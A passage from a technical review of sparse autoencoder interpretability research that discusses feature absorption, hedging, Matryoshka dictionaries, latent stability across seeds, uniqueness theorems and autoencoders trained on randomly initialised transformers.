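In the toy experiments, absorption depended on how the features occurred together. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when a specific feature occurred only with a more general one. If the specific feature came with the general one 95 per cent of the time, the general latent still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1. The researchers call this partial absorption. A user who ignored activations below 0.7 would miss those cases too.

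A small dictionary has no latent for "short", so only the S latent can supply the S direction. In a larger dictionary, each word that gets its own latent can become another case where the first-letter latent fails to fire. This may explain part of the decline that Tian and colleagues measured.

### Measuring the absorption rate

To count cases of absorption, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but for which none of the latents for that letter activated. They then estimated the ablation effect of each active latent. A token counted as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's on the score measure. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

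The absorption rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries, and it varied widely between letters. The researchers found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including some they trained on small Qwen and Llama models. Changing the width or sparsity could reduce it but not remove it.

These rates are probably too low. The measure misses general latents that fire weakly and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, because by then attention has copied the letter to the position where the model gives its answer, so ablating anything at the word has little effect.

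Absorption could also explain why the researchers had uneven results when they tried to change the model's answer. They set the latent for the correct letter to zero and gave the latent for another letter its usual value. In the best dictionaries this often worked, but the answer changed completely for some tokens and not at all for others. If the correct letter's latent was already inactive on a token, setting it to zero would have done nothing, and the absorbing latent would have kept supplying the correct letter.

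### Splitting into narrower latents

Absorption is a harmful variant of feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower latents in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues first reported feature splitting in 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts their example of a latent for base64 text that split into separate latents for letters, digits and base64 that encodes ASCII characters.

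In a simple case from the letter task, one layer 0 dictionary has a latent that fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another that fires on tokens starting with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues detect such splits with sparse probes, counting a split when adding a latent raises the probe's F1 by more than 0.03. For L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further one by less than 0.01.

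Splitting a first-letter feature into uppercase and lowercase latents need not mislead anyone, since a reader who finds both can combine them and the boundary between them is easy to state. A latent that fires on words starting with S, except "short" and some other words, has no easily stated boundary, and its exceptions can only be found by testing.

Even harmless splitting makes it unclear which dictionary has the right features. Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary size yields a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (made of features that can't be broken into smaller ones). They devised one test for completeness and another for atomicity.

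### Stitching two dictionaries together

The completeness test adds latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. A latent that lowers the reconstruction error carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. They call a latent that raises the error a reconstruction latent. The smaller dictionary already covered its information and now counts it twice. A reconstruction latent can still replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

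"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares eight dictionaries trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Testing every combination of latents would have taken too long, so the paper sorts them by cosine similarity. A latent in a larger dictionary counts as novel if its direction has a similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller one. This threshold predicted fairly well how adding the latent to the smaller dictionary would affect its reconstruction error.

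In the second-smallest dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43 per cent) were novel compared with the smallest. Adding them to the smallest dictionary reduced its squared error by almost 10 per cent. One novel latent fired on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error exceeded the larger one's by 0.48 where that latent was inactive (2.70 against 2.23) and by 0.77 where it was active (3.29 against 2.52).

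The smaller dictionary therefore left some things out, as well as describing others more coarsely. The exact share of novel latents is less certain because it depends on the threshold, which the researchers had to lower to 0.4 for two Gemma dictionaries. Retraining accounts for little of the 43 per cent, since 94 per cent of latents had a counterpart when the two dictionaries were the same size.

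Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, which ordinary splitting doesn't predict. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of coloured shapes. A small dictionary can describe three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can give each of the nine combinations its own latent, so only one is active. This description is sparser but contains no additional information.

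### A dictionary of a dictionary

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first instead of on the language model's activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four on average to describe each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary.

A latent for Albert Einstein broke into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby included parts for sport, Ireland and words starting with R. We would expect these first-letter parts from absorption, because a latent for one word that has taken over the direction for its first letter should have that direction among its parts.

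The meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. To check whether the parts made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It was right for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, against 20 per cent by chance. The test is slightly circular, because each part's description was based on all the latents that contain it, including the one being tested. But each part belongs to about 85 latents on average, so any single latent probably had little influence on the description.

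The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of a 3,072-latent dictionary trained directly on GPT-2's activations. This supports the idea that latents in large dictionaries combine features that smaller dictionaries list separately. The meta-latents leave 45 per cent of the variance unexplained, and some of it may be specific to Einstein. The test compares only directions, so it can't establish whether GPT-2 builds "Einstein" from these parts or represents him as a single unit.

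### Nested dictionaries

If the sparsity penalty causes absorption, a different training objective might prevent it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. The smallest contains the first few latents, the next contains those and some more, and so on. Each has to reconstruct the activations on its own, and the loss adds up all their errors:

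loss = Σₘ |x − x̂ₘ|²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. (Some versions add a sparsity penalty for each level.)

This makes absorption increase the loss. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the S latent but not the "short" latent. If the S latent fires on "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs (1, 0) instead of (1, 1), with a squared error of 1. If the S latent doesn't fire, the reconstruction is (0, 0) and the squared error is 2. With a sparsity penalty of λ = 0.1 at both levels, absorption raises the total loss on "short" from 1.3 to 2.14. In an ordinary autoencoder with the same penalty, absorption would lower the loss from 0.2 to 0.14.

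One study compared nested and ordinary batch top-k dictionaries with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the nested dictionary and 0.49 for the ordinary one. The nested dictionary needed one latent per letter on average, and the ordinary one needed three.

They saw the same difference in a small model trained on children's stories. A 300-latent dictionary had a latent for female words, including the names Lily and Sue. In a 1,000-latent dictionary, the female-word latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A nested dictionary with 25,000 latents had both a latent for Lily and a female-word latent that still fired on "Lily".

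The nested dictionary's drawbacks were fairly small. At the same L0, it explained 70 per cent of the variance in Gemma's activations, compared with 72 per cent for the ordinary dictionary, and it took about 50 per cent longer to train. Automated interpretability scores were similar.

### Too few latents, or too few active

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes another drawback of the nested design. Hedging occurs when a dictionary has too few latents to give each of two correlated features its own. A latent that should represent only one of the features can then lower the reconstruction error by pointing slightly towards both.

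In the earlier example, suppose there is only one latent for the 45 S-tokens like "sun" and the five instances of "short". If it points exactly along the S direction, the total squared error is 5, because it misses the other half of each "short". If it tilts about six degrees towards "short", to (0.994, 0.109), the error falls to 4.45, although the latent now describes every "sun" slightly wrongly. (These figures leave out the sparsity penalty.)

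Widening a dictionary makes absorption worse but reduces hedging. Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty, while hedging comes from the reconstruction error. Hedging also requires only a correlation between features, not a hierarchy, so it could affect far more latents.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training both the expanded dictionary and a copy without the additions. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now had their own latents, their directions should shift along the new ones by more than chance. They did at every width from 128 to 65,536, and the shift was by far the largest at widths of 4,096 and below. In one case, a new latent fired on HTML code that loads style sheets, and the old latent that changed most along its direction fired on "rel", an attribute found in such code.

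The inner levels of a nested dictionary are prone to hedging because they are narrow. Chanin and colleagues propose giving them less weight in the loss, with each level counting about 0.75 times as much as the next larger one. On Gemma 2 2B, this improved several measures over both ordinary dictionaries and equally weighted nested ones, and absorption stayed low. Heavier inner levels did better on one measure of how well researchers can remove an unwanted concept, and Chanin and colleagues could not explain why. They also show that a single set of weights can't always balance hedging and absorption for every feature.

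Choosing the wrong L0 can cause similar mixing, even if the dictionary has enough latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025; International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) tested this on activations built from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered all the features. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were correct.

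They then built the correct dictionary by hand and limited it to an L0 of 5 as well. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained dictionary, whose latents were wrong. Researchers often compare autoencoders by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, and by that measure the wrong dictionary would have ranked higher. Better initial weights wouldn't help, because training moved a smaller autoencoder away from the correct solution even when it started there.

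Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest looking for the L0 at which the dictionary's directions overlap least. This method found the true L0 in toy models, and in Gemma 2 2B its result coincided with the L0 at which sparse probes performed best. They conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have too low an L0. A low L0 also increases absorption, so both findings are reasons to use less sparse dictionaries. But the toy models were built to have a correct L0, and a language model may not have one.

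None of these remedies ensures that a dictionary's features are stable. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

### Hierarchy or no basic units

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of atomic features, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task. They are unsure whether such a set exists. Bussmann and colleagues blame the training objective for the problems of large dictionaries. The two positions are compatible, because a network could have such a set even if ordinary autoencoders fail to find it.

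Splitting and absorption can't show that a network lacks basic features. Absorption occurred in toy networks whose features the researchers had defined themselves, so we should expect it if basic features exist and some imply others. The ablation of "short" is also evidence for a basic feature beneath the latents, because the part of latent 1085 that mattered was the direction a probe had learned from S-words in general. Gemma seems to use one direction for "starts with S", even though the dictionary divided it between latents.

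Splitting may not always reflect a hierarchy. A larger dictionary might divide a latent for dates into latents for centuries, then decades, then single years. These would look like a hierarchy, but if the network represented time as a continuous quantity, the divisions would depend only on how many latents were available. If the network had a finite list of features, splitting should eventually stop. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, the squared error fell from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, and the last doubling reduced it by only 0.07. These diminishing gains are consistent with both a long list of rare features and a continuum that latents divide ever more finely.

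To tell these apart, researchers need to know whether the network uses the general concept as a unit, as Gemma seems to do with the letter S. They could test this for first letters because spelling gave them a complete set of labels for training the probe. For a concept such as deception, people would first have to agree on the labels, and a case the latent missed could look like a disagreement about the definition.

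## Two dictionaries trained with different random seeds

Researchers can check whether latents reappear by training a second dictionary with a different seed, which requires no labels. If autoencoders find the features that a network uses, both dictionaries should contain roughly the same ones. They did in the GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, where 94 per cent of latents had a counterpart. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) reports much less agreement.

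### Pairing the latents

Paulo and Belrose trained top-k autoencoders on several language models, including GPT-2, SmolLM, Pythia 160M and Llama 3 8B. Their most detailed tests used autoencoders with 32,768 latents, trained on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M over 8 billion tokens of text. Each autoencoder received the same text in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the researchers first had to pair each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Suppose latent A1 in the first dictionary has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with B1 and B2 in the second, and A2 has similarities of 0.85 and 0.3. Both A1 and A2 are closest to B1. The algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because 0.8 + 0.85 is more than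 0.9 + 0.3.

They ran the algorithm once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7. The two Pythia dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their latents. Two dictionaries with about 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent.

Most of the other latents had no close counterpart in the second dictionary. The similarities formed a high cluster and a low one, and the pairs in the low cluster usually responded to unrelated things. The exact share is less certain because an earlier EleutherAI post on the same work gives 53 per cent for the same Pythia layer and dictionary size.

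The share of latents without a counterpart fell slowly as the number of seeds increased. With nine dictionaries, about 35 per cent of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The decline fitted a curve that levels off above zero, which suggests that some latents would have no counterpart however many seeds were used.

### What changes the overlap

Dictionaries shared fewer latents when they were wider or had more latents active at once. Longer training increased the overlap. Overlap was fairly constant across the middle layers but lower in the early and last layers. On GPT-2, autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more than top-k autoencoders. That helps explain the earlier figure of 94 per cent, which came from smaller dictionaries trained with ReLU.

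Absorption is probably not the main cause of the disagreement. Both increase in wider dictionaries, but absorption also increases when fewer latents are active, and the dictionaries agreed more in that case. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function's many local optima, which mean that different starting weights can lead to different solutions. Top-k may make this worse because a latent switches on or off abruptly when it enters or leaves the top k.

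Some of the unshared latents were meaningful. In detection scoring, where guessing would score 0.5, the average was 0.72, and latents that reappeared in more dictionaries tended to score higher. But one latent that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases scored 0.865 without a close match in the other dictionary. Its partner there had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words, so anyone who trained only that dictionary would have missed the country-name latent.

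### Why one score is 0.80 and another 42 per cent

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing that the field should prioritise consistency, consider such results too pessimistic. They measure agreement by the average similarity of matched latents:

PW-MCC = (1/n) × max Σ |cos(aᵢ, a′ⱼ)|

The pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) is a maximum over all one-to-one pairings of the n latents in each dictionary. It uses absolute values, so opposite directions count as the same. Top-k dictionaries with 16,384 latents, trained on the residual stream of Pythia 160M, had a PW-MCC of 0.80.

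The score of 0.80 is an average similarity, not the share of latents that the dictionaries had in common. The share of pairs above 0.7 would be 100 per cent if every pair had a similarity of 0.8, but 50 per cent if half had a similarity of 1 and half 0.6. In one pair of the paper's dictionaries, 83 per cent of latents had a similarity above 0.58, so at most 83 per cent could have passed a threshold of 0.7, and fewer if the encoder weights also had to match.

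Song and colleagues also used a narrower dictionary and a different part of the network. For each type of autoencoder, they chose the settings that gave the highest PW-MCC over three runs. Their 0.80 therefore shows what careful tuning can achieve, which was their aim. Other users should expect somewhat less.

EleutherAI chose a similarity threshold of 0.7 because it excluded more than 99 per cent of latents whose encoder and decoder gave different partners. Two directions with that similarity are still about 46 degrees apart. But chance can't explain such matches, because the nearest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.15. When EleutherAI removed the threshold and required only that the encoder and decoder agree on the partner, more than 30 per cent of latents still failed to match at a width of 131,000.

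Matched latents with more similar directions also tend to have more similar meanings. Song and colleagues asked a language model to rate how similar the descriptions of the two latents in each pair were, from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.28 for pairs with directional similarity above 0.58, 4.12 for those between 0.34 and 0.58, and 1.71 for the least similar pairs.

Two dictionaries can learn similar directions and still activate different latents on the same input. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained top-k dictionaries on Pythia 160M with 40 latents active per token. The average similarity between matched directions was 0.813, but only 39.8 per cent of the latents active in either dictionary on a given input were active in both. The dictionaries therefore shared about 23 of their 40 active latents, so two explanations of the same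 output, each listing one dictionary's active latents, would differ in about 17 of the 40.

### Right answers that disagree

Song and colleagues also trained autoencoders on artificial data with known features, so they could compare the agreement between runs with how accurately the runs recovered those features. In the simplest case, with 16 features in eight dimensions and three active at a time, the directions learned by a top-k autoencoder had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for an autoencoder with an L1 penalty.

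The number of latents mattered as well:

| True features | Latents | Similarity to the true features | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With too many latents, several can fit one feature about equally well, and different runs may learn different ones. The table exaggerates this effect because accuracy is measured on only the 80 best-matched latents, while agreement is measured on all 160. Still, two dictionaries can disagree even if both contain every true feature.

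With too few latents, the dictionaries represented common features better than rare ones. Similarly, in the Pythia dictionaries, latents that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent latents.

The finding that top-k dictionaries are more consistent than those with an L1 penalty contradicts Paulo and Belrose. (Song and colleagues cite the 30 per cent figure as a result for standard autoencoders, but it came from top-k autoencoders.) In the artificial data, a fixed number of features was active, and the top-k autoencoder was given that number, which favoured it. On Pythia, the dictionaries with an L1 penalty contained many latents that rarely fired, which lowered their average consistency. These conditions may not hold elsewhere, so it would be unwise to treat either method as generally more stable.

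### The probability that a latent reappears

A single pair of dictionaries can't show whether a missing latent would have appeared with another seed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 top-k dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active per token. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7:

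reappearance probability = (dictionaries with a match) / 95

A latent counted as stable if its score was at least 0.95 and unstable if its score was at most 0.05. The average score was about 0.75, but few latents were close to it. Roughly half were stable, and about one in ten was unstable.

This method lets several latents match the same one. That made almost no difference, since one-to-one matching gave nearly the same set of matched latents. The type of autoencoder mattered much more:

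| Autoencoder | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Batch top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 penalty gave the most stable dictionary and the worst reconstruction, but greater stability does not always mean worse reconstruction. A JumpReLU dictionary with 93 active latents and a top-k dictionary with 80 both explained 90.2 per cent of the variance, but 3.8 per cent of the JumpReLU latents were unstable, compared with 11.8 per cent of the top-k latents.

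The effect of width was less consistent than Paulo and Belrose had found. As the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents fell from 21.9 to 8.8 per cent in layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6.2 to 46.8 per cent in layer 7 of Pythia 160M. Longer training reduced instability on GPT-2 at first, but about 8 per cent of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

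### What stable and unstable latents do

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much stable and unstable latents contribute by setting some of each to zero. Unstable latents fire less often (on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones), so the researchers removed four times as many of them. This removed about 1.6 times as many individual activations but hardly changed the reconstruction, whereas removing the smaller number of stable latents made it much worse. The result was the same when they put the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how well the model predicted the next token.

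Unstable latents tend to fire on the surface form of words, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, a capital letter or a punctuation mark. Stable latents more often fire on phrases and grammatical roles, such as "so as to" or reflexive pronouns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3 per cent of the descriptions of stable ones. In a test with 100 descriptions, GPT-5 used the descriptions alone to distinguish stable from unstable latents with 88 per cent accuracy.

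That makes instability less worrying for someone who wants to know roughly what GPT-2 is doing. It matters more to someone who needs a complete explanation, since small contributions can add up.

Training dozens of dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict which latents are stable from a single dictionary. They trained dictionaries with three seeds on Pythia 70M and fitted a classifier to six statistics, including how often a latent fires and how close its ten nearest neighbours are. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the classifier ranked the stable one higher 87 per cent of the time. Ranking by firing frequency alone was right 61 per cent of the time.

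Crowding was the best single predictor of stability, at 82 per cent, and latents with close neighbours were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, reasoning that every run would have to find an isolated direction. They suggest that crowded regions hold important concepts to which every run devotes many latents.

A match in a crowded region could also be accidental, because one run might have a latent near any direction learned in another run. To check, the researchers compared when matched latents fired. The activations of stable latents had a median correlation of 0.90 with those of their best matches and at most 0.03 with those of their second-best matches. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. So matched latents usually seem to be the same latent.

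The stability figures may still be too high. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all used the same data order in every run, which probably makes the dictionaries easier to match.

### The same space with different axes

Latents that don't reappear may still have something in common. Suppose that one dictionary contains the directions

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

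and another contains

(2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3.

All six directions have length 1, and the three in each dictionary are perpendicular. The cosine similarity between a direction in the first dictionary and one in the second is an entry of the direction from the second dictionary, so it is either 0.667 or −0.333. The dictionaries share no latents at a threshold of 0.7, but they share all three at 0.65, because each direction can be matched with a different partner at a similarity of 0.667. Their PW-MCC is 0.667.

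Yet the two sets span the same three-dimensional space. The vector (3, 0, 0) is 3 times the first direction in the first dictionary. In the second, it is 2 times the first direction plus 2 times the second minus the third. Both reconstructions are exact if latents can be negative.

When two dictionaries reconstruct activations equally well, sparsity can still favor one of them. If most activations lie along the axes of the first dictionary, that dictionary usually uses one latent where the other uses three, so training should favor it. If the activations point in all directions equally, neither dictionary is sparser, and the random seed may determine which one training produces.

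Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The main dimensions of the space spanned by one dictionary's unstable latents described the unstable latents of other dictionaries almost as well as those dictionaries' own main dimensions did. Measured by effective rank, the unstable latents filled 59 to 65 per cent of the 768 dimensions, while an equal number of stable latents filled about 80 per cent. But 59 per cent is about 450 dimensions, and two subspaces that large would overlap considerably by chance. A classifier trained to recognise the directions of unstable latents in one dictionary worked nearly as well in another, which is better evidence that unstable latents come from a particular region.

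The researchers then built artificial data in which they knew the cause. The data had 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 confined to a single plane, and each example was the sum of eight features. The other 80 features reappeared in almost every run. The latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25 per cent of the time, but the subspaces those latents spanned were much more similar across runs than expected by chance.

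The 20 features still had definite directions, which the autoencoders failed to find. The researchers partly recovered them by taking examples with one active unstable latent, adding back what the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, and clustering the results. This required knowing how many features to look for, so it isn't yet a practical method, but it shows that a latent can be unstable even when there is a definite feature to find. A latent could also be unstable because the network represents something with several dimensions and no preferred axes, in which case there would be no correct set of latents to recover.

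### What the theorems guarantee

Mathematicians studied when sparse descriptions are unique long before sparse autoencoders existed. One condition uses the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one is a weighted sum of the others. If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation vector has two different descriptions with at most k latents each. Subtracting one such description from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2k directions that equals zero, so the spark would be at most 2k.

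The pentagon of five features in two dimensions has a spark of 3, because any three directions in a plane are dependent. Descriptions with one active feature are therefore unique, but those with two need not be, which is why features 1 and 3 together looked exactly like a weaker feature 2. In 768 dimensions the spark can be as high as 769, which would make descriptions with up to 384 active latents unique. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that there is no known efficient way to compute the spark of a large dictionary.

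That result is about one dictionary. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem about two, which says that they must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their latents, if both satisfy the spark condition, both reconstruct the data exactly with k latents, and the data contain a suitable set of

k × C(n, k)²

examples. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from n. For their smallest artificial data set, with 16 latents and three active, this is 940,800 examples, and they used 50,000. With 16,384 latents and 64 active, the number has more than 360 digits.

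The experiments show that dictionaries can agree with far fewer examples than the theorem requires, and the theorem doesn't explain why. It also assumes that autoencoders reconstruct activations exactly, which real ones don't. Finally, it describes perfect solutions but doesn't establish whether training will find one, and Paulo and Belrose think the problem is that training settles in local optima.

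Nelson and colleagues prove a result for imperfect reconstruction. They require the dictionary D to roughly preserve the length of the list of latent activations z:

(1 − δ)|z|² ≤ |Dz|² ≤ (1 + δ)|z|²

This only has to hold for combinations of latents that come from pairs of actual inputs. The latents must also occur in sufficiently varied combinations and at varied strengths. Two dictionaries that meet these conditions have nearly the same directions and activations, and the difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. The researchers also prove that some dictionaries allow equally accurate reconstructions with different active latents, so agreement on the directions doesn't guarantee agreement on which latents are active.

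Other theorems make different assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) limits how many features can be present in one example, but does not require the total number of features to be known. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes a result by Cui and colleagues for extremely sparse features, no two of whose directions have a positive dot product. At most 1,536 directions can meet this condition in 768 dimensions, far fewer than the number of latents in most of these dictionaries.

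A dictionary can be stable without being correct. The theorem by Nelson and colleagues requires that, for each latent, some two inputs share that latent and no other. Suppose that one latent fires on "short" and another fires on every word starting with S, including "short". Any two inputs that share the first latent then also share the second, which violates the condition. If absorption stops the S latent from firing on "short", this violation disappears. Absorption can therefore help a dictionary meet the conditions for agreement, even though it makes the S latent worse at detecting words that start with S.

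### Methods that make dictionaries agree

It is easy to make dictionaries agree if they don't have to be accurate. Two autoencoders with the same fixed list of directions would agree perfectly, but we would learn nothing about the network from them. Less obviously, a shared seed may have helped researchers who matched latents between neighbouring layers in Gemma Scope. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the Gemma Scope autoencoders started from the same seed.

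*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) added a penalty on the squared size of the autoencoder's weights. On Pythia 70M, the share of live latents that reappeared across three seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the penalty left about 90 per cent of the latents inactive, with only 1,699 of 16,384 still live in the dictionary used for steering. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less steeply than their share, from at most about 330 to about 600.

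The penalty raised the share of latents with a decoder match above 0.7 from under 10 per cent to about half. Lim and colleagues, working on the same layer of the same model with half as many latents, found that 64 per cent matched in both other runs without any penalty. Differences in training may account for much of the gap, because the stable share in Lim and colleagues' dictionaries rose steeply between 50 million and 1 billion training tokens.

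Steering succeeded in 13.0 per cent of attempts with the penalty and 6.3 per cent without it. The first figure excludes 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised dictionary because they had no valid description. Counting them as failures would lower the rate to 8 per cent. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty helps mainly by leaving a dictionary of a better size. They did not train a smaller dictionary without the penalty to test this, so it is unclear whether the surviving latents are better or there are just fewer of them.

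Nelson and colleagues changed the autoencoder instead. Allowing latents to take negative values, so that one latent can replace an opposite pair, raised the overlap between active latents on Pythia 160M from 0.398 to 0.631. A more powerful encoder gave nearly perfect agreement on artificial data. On Pythia, it reconstructed activations best but had the worst agreement of the four versions. All four versions detected known concepts about equally well, with accuracies between 0.906 and 0.909, so greater agreement did not make the latents noticeably more useful for that task.

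Archetypal dictionaries, which Fel and colleagues proposed for vision models in 2025, tie each direction to examples from the data. This constraint made the dictionaries more stable across seeds. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text, they couldn't get competitive reconstructions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* puts the latents in a fixed order, using a training objective like that of nested dictionaries. This removes some of the freedom to rearrange the latents, but the order imposed by training may not match one in the network.

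A more direct approach is to train many dictionaries and keep the latents that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary and had a higher average interpretability score (0.850 compared with 0.818). It did slightly worse on two tests of removing concepts. Some of its latents became less likely to reappear during the further training, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

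*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* recommends stability as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check" in its International Conference on Machine Learning abstract. The masking experiments support this, because the latents that reappeared were the ones GPT-2's predictions depended on most. But the experiments don't show that each stable latent corresponds to a single feature. Lim and colleagues also caution that two latents can fire on the same tokens without playing the same causal role.

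Such a filter would also remove some latents that people want. It would discard the latent for country names in Supreme Court citations if it didn't reappear in other runs, even though its description predicts well when it fires. Rare latents are the least likely to reappear, so someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour would have to examine the unstable latents too, or search for the behaviour with a probe.

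## A dictionary trained on a network with random weights

A latent that reappears with every seed could still describe the text rather than the network, because every dictionary learns from activations on the same text. Training a dictionary on a network with random weights can show how much the text contributes. Bricken and colleagues did this in 2023 with a one-layer model. Many of the dictionary's latents fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary subsets of LaTeX or computer code, and the researchers couldn't find descriptions that made much sense. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text has by itself.

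Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger version of the experiment and used automated scores instead of personal judgement. Trained and random networks scored similarly. In the first version of their paper, from January 2025, they wrote that the two produce similarly interpretable latents. They presented a revised version at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. It is more cautious and attributes the similarity to shortcomings in the scores.

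### Five versions of the same network

The researchers used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and prepared each one in five versions:

| Version | Weights of the layers | Vector for each input token |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | The model's own starting weights | The model's own starting values |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Trained |
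| Fully randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Random, but the same whenever the token occurs |
| Control | Trained | New random noise each time the token occurs |

They trained top-k autoencoders on the residual stream at several depths, with 32 latents active per token and 64 times as many latents as dimensions. They sampled 100 latents from each dictionary. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters described each latent, then acted as the judge in fuzzing, which tests a description token by token. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a genuine example above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

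The random networks scored close to the trained one, and the control scored about 0.5. The pattern held across model sizes and with a second scoring method. The random networks were also closer to the trained network than to the control on measures of reconstruction, such as the variance explained. Another common measure is how well the network still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations. It can't be used for this comparison, because a random network predicts text badly with or without the replacement.

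The scores also depended little on the quality of the dictionary. On the model with one billion parameters, a dictionary with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active latents per token reconstructed activations much worse than the standard dictionary, but its latents scored about as well.

### Where trained and random networks differ

Heap and colleagues suspected that the random networks had simpler latents. To test this, they measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens, using entropy:

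H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of the latent's total activation, over its strongest examples, that falls on token t. Entropy is 0 if the latent fires on only one token and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. Entropy increased from layer to layer in the trained networks but stayed low in the randomised ones.
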